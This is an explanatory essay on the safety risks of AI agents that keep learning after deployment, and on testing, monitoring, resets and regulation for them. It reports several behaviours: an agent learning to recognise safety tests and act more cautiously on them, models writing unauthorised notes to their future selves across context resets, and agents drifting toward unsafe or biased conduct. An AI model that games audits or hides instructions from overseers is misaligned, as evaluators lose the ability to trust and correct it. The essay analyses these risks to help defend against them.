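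Character training may help an agent keep its values stable. The post expresses cautious optimism that better character training will make a model's character difficult to override, even with a lot of later fine-tuning. It suggests that developers who update weights in service could add a little character training before releasing each new version. In partial support, Minder and colleagues found that values reinforced from the start of pretraining weakened less under later training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) also cites work by Tagade and others, who report that strengthening a model's sense of identity reduces emergent misalignment and can reverse it.

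The main reason to expect a broad character to last longer in service than a single trained rule is that far more of the model's training supports it. A model's reluctance to deceive people, for example, is reinforced by many examples of honesty in different settings, so a run of good ratings for dishonest answers would have more training to counteract. Han and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, since their models lost a trained habit within five rounds. But that habit was the use of a coding tool, and little else in the models' training supported it once it stopped being rewarded.

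## Testing and correcting a system that keeps changing

Safety training is usually among the last changes a developer makes to a model's weights. The developer then tests the model and releases that same version. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage of safety work. Developers lose this advantage when an agent keeps learning after deployment, because months of disputes, ratings and notes come after the safety training and can weaken its effects.

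Test results also go out of date. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change as users accept or reject its suggestions. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware and has little ability to exploit security flaws. Over six months, security researchers discuss such flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Most users who object to a refusal are honest, so it learns to refuse less. It may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions typical of a safety test and answer them more cautiously, in which case repeating the original tests would give false reassurance.

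CodeBot's weights change, but agents with fixed weights have a similar problem. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents stored experience from web tasks or harmless household tasks and were then given harmful instructions. They became less safe even though the model stayed the same. According to the abstract of a talk, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, many methods of evaluation and alignment assume a single base model that never changes.

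### Why months of memory are hard to fake

An auditing program such as Petri can put a frozen model through thousands of scenarios. To audit an experienced agent before release, the developer would also have to supply its experience. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* repeats Alex Mallen's argument that a developer could generate a memory as large as a real one but would struggle to reproduce its chains of cause and effect.

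Agent B's notes contain such a chain, in which a careless summary led to a new meaning of "customer", which led to a rule about paying sellers within a day. Sellers who noticed the rule might then have started to describe their disputes differently. A program that wrote three months of plausible notes in one go would probably miss these effects. To capture them, the developer would have to simulate the work itself, with buyers and sellers who react to each decision. At 50 disputes a day, a single 90-day history requires simulating 4,500 disputes before the first test question.

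Developers could instead audit copies of working agents at regular intervals. These copies would have real memories, but the agents would already have been making decisions for weeks. The easiest option is to test with little or no memory and hope that the results still hold as memories build up. According to the post, there is reason for cautious optimism about this for agents that learn through text and can't move far from the tested version. Memory also complicates AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a misaligned model, because a monitor may lack memories that the agent has.

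### Dangerous knowledge acquired later

Some developers remove dangerous material, such as details of biological weapons, from a model's training data. The post cites work by O'Brien and others that found this to be the strongest defence against attackers who fine-tune a model to misuse it. A frozen model can still read the missing material in its context, but it can absorb only a limited amount there and loses it when the session ends. An agent that learns after deployment could build up the same knowledge over months.

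An operator can filter what an agent learns from, but an attacker can spread harmful material over many sessions. A company that offers fine-tuning can inspect a customer's whole dataset at once, while a filter on a working agent might process only one innocent-looking chemistry question at a time. Filtering is easier when the agent stores its memory as text, because the operator can check everything the agent has kept. Removing material before a model's initial training may still shape its early tendencies, even if the model can learn that material later.

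The same problem affects information about safety measures. A developer can leave descriptions of its monitoring out of the training data, but an agent may come across them during deployment and save them to memory.

### Simulated histories and forecasts

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system changes over time as well as its condition at release. They describe a system after turn t of session s by a behavioral profile, b(s, t), which contains its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do, such as refusing certain requests or telling the truth). The profile leaves out particular facts, such as a remembered password, and the system's tools and permissions. These matter greatly in some situations but aren't general traits.

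Evaluators would first map the profiles a system can reach and estimate how likely it is to reach each one. For the marketplace, they might start 200 copies of agent B in a sandbox, a closed test environment. Some copies would work through disputes the evaluators had written, others would deal with simulated buyers and sellers, and others would choose what to investigate. Feedback could come from fixed rules, simulated ratings or the agent's own reflection. After each simulated week, the evaluators would switch off learning and give every copy the same tests. If 30 of the 200 ended up favouring sellers, the company would know that ordinary work can easily make the agent favour sellers.

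Evaluators would then use these records to train a monitor that predicts a working agent's later test results from its current state and likely next inputs. The monitor would have to estimate its own uncertainty and raise an alarm when an agent became hard to predict, but it wouldn't need to model how the agent's memory works. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect the map to matter most when harmless use gradually goes wrong, and the forecasts when somebody is deliberately steering an agent. They cite a simple precedent by Bigelow and others, who predicted how a language model's behavior would change as evidence accumulated in its context.

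Existing results suggest that some changes will be much easier to forecast than others. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, models that trained on their own coding problems became less safe gradually, so a monitor could have forecast further decline from the trend. Their customer service agent's behavior was stable until one highly rated refund changed it. Test scores alone would have given no warning, though a monitor that also checked the agent's memory might have detected the refund.

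Evaluators may also have to test every model separately. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured changes in the assistant persona of 23 models during long coding sessions. Some changed substantially, but neither a model's family nor its level of reasoning was enough to predict how much its persona would change.

### Chaos and attractors

Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two possible obstacles, both from the mathematics of dynamical systems. One is chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially:

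gap after t sessions = initial gap × e^(λt)

The number λ is called a Lyapunov exponent, and the gap grows whenever λ is positive. If the gap doubles every session, two agents that differ by 0.1% will differ by 10% before the end of the seventh. Measuring the initial state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only ten sessions. Weather forecasts fail at long range for this reason, even though meteorologists know the equations well.

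The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, which are states it settles into depending on where it starts. A Hopfield network, an early type of neural network, stores patterns as attractors. Given a damaged pattern, it settles on one of the stored ones, and a tester who sees it settle on one pattern learns nothing about the others. An agent's notes could have a similar effect, because what it has stored influences what it retrieves and writes next. Agent B's definition of "customer" led to more notes in favour of sellers, and good ratings from sellers would have reinforced them.

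Testing can easily miss a rare attractor. If none of 300 simulated histories ends badly, evaluators can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. With 100,000 agents in use, that could still mean up to about 1,000 bad outcomes. The calculation also assumes that the simulated histories are a fair sample of real ones, but an attacker would look for an unusual history that causes harm.

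A single example can prove that a system is chaotic or has a bad attractor, but no number of good runs can prove the opposite. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider both obstacles plausible for current designs and have not measured how serious they are. They suggest that developers choose learning methods that avoid them. One option is a contractive update, which makes differences shrink. For example, suppose each update halves the old memory before adding a new lesson:

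m_new = 0.5 × m + lesson

After ten identical updates, a difference of 1 between two agents falls to about 0.001, so forecasts become easy. But an old lesson fades just as quickly unless it keeps coming up. The design is predictable because it forgets, which is a serious drawback in a system meant to remember. Another option is to stop an agent from accumulating experience beyond the point where forecasts are reliable.

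### Objections to testing trajectories

Pacchiardi and colleagues respond to two possible objections. The first is that any general-purpose system that learns will have these problems. They reply that nobody can know this without evidence, which evaluators could start collecting from today's assistants. The second is that developers already can't test every agent, since users build new ones around the same model. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that those agents also learn, at least within a session, so testing them includes testing how they change. That is true, but it adds to a job that developers already can't finish.

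Other critics think existing methods are enough. Filters on a system's output will catch plainly harmful text, but they may miss a new tendency or detect it only after it has caused harm. Developers already use adversarial tests and trial fine-tuning to see how a model might behave. Pacchiardi and colleagues want to add information about what has actually happened to a particular agent, which a test before release cannot include.

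Researchers in traditional online learning use a simpler method: they test the system after every update. This works when a system learns a short list of well-defined tasks, but it is impractical for an assistant that learns separately from each of a million users. The argument for forecasting is strongest for such an assistant, because the alternative is to leave most versions untested.

### Reading and filtering what an agent saves

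Developers can also take the simpler step of having a person or program check each note before the agent saves it, which should catch plainly bad ones. Bad notes are a realistic concern. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI found models in training that wrote unauthorised instructions into summaries carried past a context reset.

False alarms are one drawback of filtering the notes that agents save. Suppose 1,000 agents save 10,000 notes a day, of which 10 are harmful. A filter that catches 90% of harmful notes and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest will stop 9 harmful notes a day and miss one, but it will also block about 200 useful notes. The company must then pay somebody to review the blocked notes or lose the lessons in the useful ones.

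A change can also look harmless and still have bad effects. Shao and colleagues let a system improve its own procedure for writing code. It settled on producing three answers and combining them, a change few reviewers would have questioned. Its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the combining step could favour a more detailed answer over a safer one.

Tool programs that an agent saves for later use need more than one check. In another test by Shao and colleagues, eight models each did 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, and the agent could write a tool for it. The second was riskier, such as unpacking an archive that might contain a malicious file path. The agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. In slightly over half of these cases the tool was faulty, so scanning it when the agent saved it might have caught the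 problem. In the others the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely. Shao and colleagues recommend checking tools both when an agent saves them and when it reuses them, but they didn't test this.

Warnings are easy to add and help somewhat. When Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references instead of rules, the rate of harmful shortcuts fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Telling Qwen3-235B to check outside software for safety raised its refusals of programs with hidden malicious code from 7.3% to 69.0%, though almost a third still got through.

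### Limits on drift

If an agent's weights change, the developer can penalise updates that move it far from the tested version. *Objective Matters* (2026) reports that fine-tuning with one such penalty, a KL penalty, caused almost no change in narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, as measured by a standard questionnaire, however much training the models received. This is encouraging about broad changes of character but less so about narrow ones, because an agent's outputs can stay close to the tested version's on average even if the few words that decide whether a customer gets a refund are reversed.

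A strict limit also restricts useful learning. The self-distillation method in the Wikipedia experiment stayed close to an earlier model and did badly on facts that had changed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests automatically sending an agent back for testing when it drifts past the limit. It also suggests keeping the parts of a model that learn separate from the parts responsible for safe behavior, though developers don't yet know how to divide a language model that way.

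Another approach is to measure drift inside the network. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in a model's activations that tracks how close the model is to its usual assistant persona. Developers could monitor this direction during use, and limiting activations along it can reduce drift, but making such interventions work in a commercial service is still an open problem. The measure might also miss agent B, which could favour sellers while sounding like an ordinary assistant.

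The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative would like to monitor the mechanisms behind safe behavior directly. If researchers knew which 50 internal features made a model refuse harmful requests, they could check those features after every update and perhaps catch damage before it showed in the model's answers. But current methods mostly describe a fixed network, and there are no mature methods for tracking a feature as the network learns.

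### Saved versions and resets

An operator that keeps earlier versions of an agent can restore one without first finding the fault. But the reset removes everything the agent has learned since that version was saved, including what was useful. Suppose each day's lessons save the operator $1 on every later day. Over 90 days without a reset, the lessons save $4,005. If the operator clears the agent's memory every 30 days, they save $1,305, about two-thirds less.

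Frequent backups reduce the loss. If the company saves a version every 30 days, and discovers on day 70 a fault that began on day 40, it has to return to day 30 and loses ten days of sound lessons along with the doubtful ones. Daily backups would avoid this and, for a file of notes, take up almost no space. For a model like Composer 2.5, with about a terabyte of weights, saving a version every five hours would fill roughly 150 terabytes in a month. A log of what each update changed would help the company choose the right version and restore the good lessons afterwards.

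A reset affects only what the agent does next, and it works only if it removes the cause of the problem. *ContextEcho* found that summarising a long session did not reliably restore a model's original persona, so shortening the context is not a reliable substitute for clearing it.

### Periodic retesting

Repeated tests can catch gradual changes that don't show up in any single note, but they take many sessions when every agent has its own memory. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's method, reports 2,300 sessions per model. At that rate, auditing 1,000 separate agents would take 2.3 million sessions every week. Testing a random 20 would take only 46,000, but if ten of the 1,000 had gone wrong, the sample would include none of them about 82% of the time.

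Cursor can test every new version of Composer because its users share the same weights. Even so, Jackson and colleagues found out through monitoring that Composer had begun to avoid risky edits. Retesting therefore works best alongside reports from users, much as drug regulators collect reports of side effects after approving a medicine.

An agent that learns from test questions and its scores may get better at passing tests without becoming safer. The operator can avoid this by testing a copy with learning switched off, then discarding it. The copy may still recognise a test from something the original agent read at work. An agent that changes as suddenly as the one with the refunds could also do a lot of harm between weekly tests.

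### Repeated character training

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests updating models in a cycle like Cursor's and adding a little character training each day before the updated model returns to service. Cursor's account describes fast updates but no character training, so the combination is still a proposal.

Experiments on restoring safe behavior have given mixed results. Minder and colleagues largely restored refusals by replaying old safety examples, while Shao and colleagues recovered only a few percentage points with brief safety training. Safety training seems better suited to restoring general caution than to correcting a particular mistake. More training on honesty might not correct agent B's mistaken idea of a customer, and if the mistake is in its notes, the scaffold will load it again in the next session.

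The extra training also takes time. If it added an hour to Cursor's five-hour cycle, the company could release four versions a day instead of almost five, and the feedback it trained on would be slightly older. Too much character training could also weaken the new skills the update was meant to add.

### Approval before lessons enter the weights

Developers could require separate approval before an agent's lessons move from notes into its weights, where people can no longer easily read or delete them. The agent would first use each lesson as a note, and reviewers would check whether it helped on new cases. Reviewing 200 lessons a week at three minutes each would take ten hours.

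Waiting does little harm when the lesson is a fact or a procedure, because the agent can use a written note in the meantime. It does more harm when the lesson is a skill that is hard to put into words, and these skills are also the hardest to review.

After approving each lesson, the developer still has to test the new weights before releasing them, because models have become less safe after training on coding problems that contained nothing harmful. The developer also has to be ready to reject an update even if every lesson in it looked sensible.

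### What Anthropic tested in 2026

Anthropic's publications from 2026 describe extensive testing before release. In July, Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 5 from safety evaluations, an automated audit of the model's behavior, and monitoring of its use inside the company. Opus 5 did better on the audit than any earlier Claude model.

*Automated Behavioral Audit* explains how the method worked in April. An investigator model starts from one of about 1,150 written scenarios, and a judge model scores the tested model on roughly 30 aspects of its behavior. The investigator can write the system prompt, play the user, invent tool results and rewind the conversation. It could also give the tested model invented memories, but these would have the weakness Mallen described, because nobody would have experienced the events in them. Anthropic's alignment researchers acknowledge that simulated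 deployments "are never perfect replicas of real ones", and that models may behave differently if they recognise a test.

Anthropic tests what memory adds to a model's abilities. When it gave models persistent files while they played the card game Slay the Spire, the files improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. This is useful evidence about learning, but the agent's conduct needs a separate test with the same files in place.

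### Laws written for a finished product

The law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that much AI regulation treats a model as a finished product. Parts of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which serves as a rough measure of ability. That measure becomes less reliable if a model gains abilities in use. Notes are an extreme case because they can make an agent more capable without any further training. Audits that a law requires before release, like a developer's own pre-release tests, can miss changes that happen afterward.

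The EU AI Act makes some provision for high-risk systems that keep learning. Article 43 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the legal requirements) after a "substantial modification". Changes that the provider planned and documented at the original assessment do not count, so a provider could allow a system to learn within stated limits. An unplanned change that affected the system's compliance would require a new assessment, but somebody would first have to notice it. Drift limits and update logs would help providers define the planned changes and detect unplanned ones.

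Learning after deployment also makes it harder to decide who is responsible for harm. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's ordinary use gradually makes it discriminate again. The insurance agent caused the change without meaning to and may have had no way to detect it. The developer understands the model best but no longer controls what it learns. The software company is between them and knows the industry's rules.

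Some lawyers and policy experts would regulate AI companies' overall practices instead of individual models. Wilf-Townsend thinks continual learning could weaken this approach too, since important changes would happen after the company had finished its work. How much it would weaken the approach depends on where the learning takes place. A company that hosts all users' versions can inspect, limit and restore them, but it has far less control over a version running on a user's own computer.

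Regulators could respond by requiring continuous monitoring of individual agents or by restricting how developers allow their models to learn. Monitoring would give regulators current information, but inspectors would have to read some of each agent's memory, which may contain its user's private business. Restrictions on learning would avoid that intrusion but would prevent some useful learning in every agent they covered.
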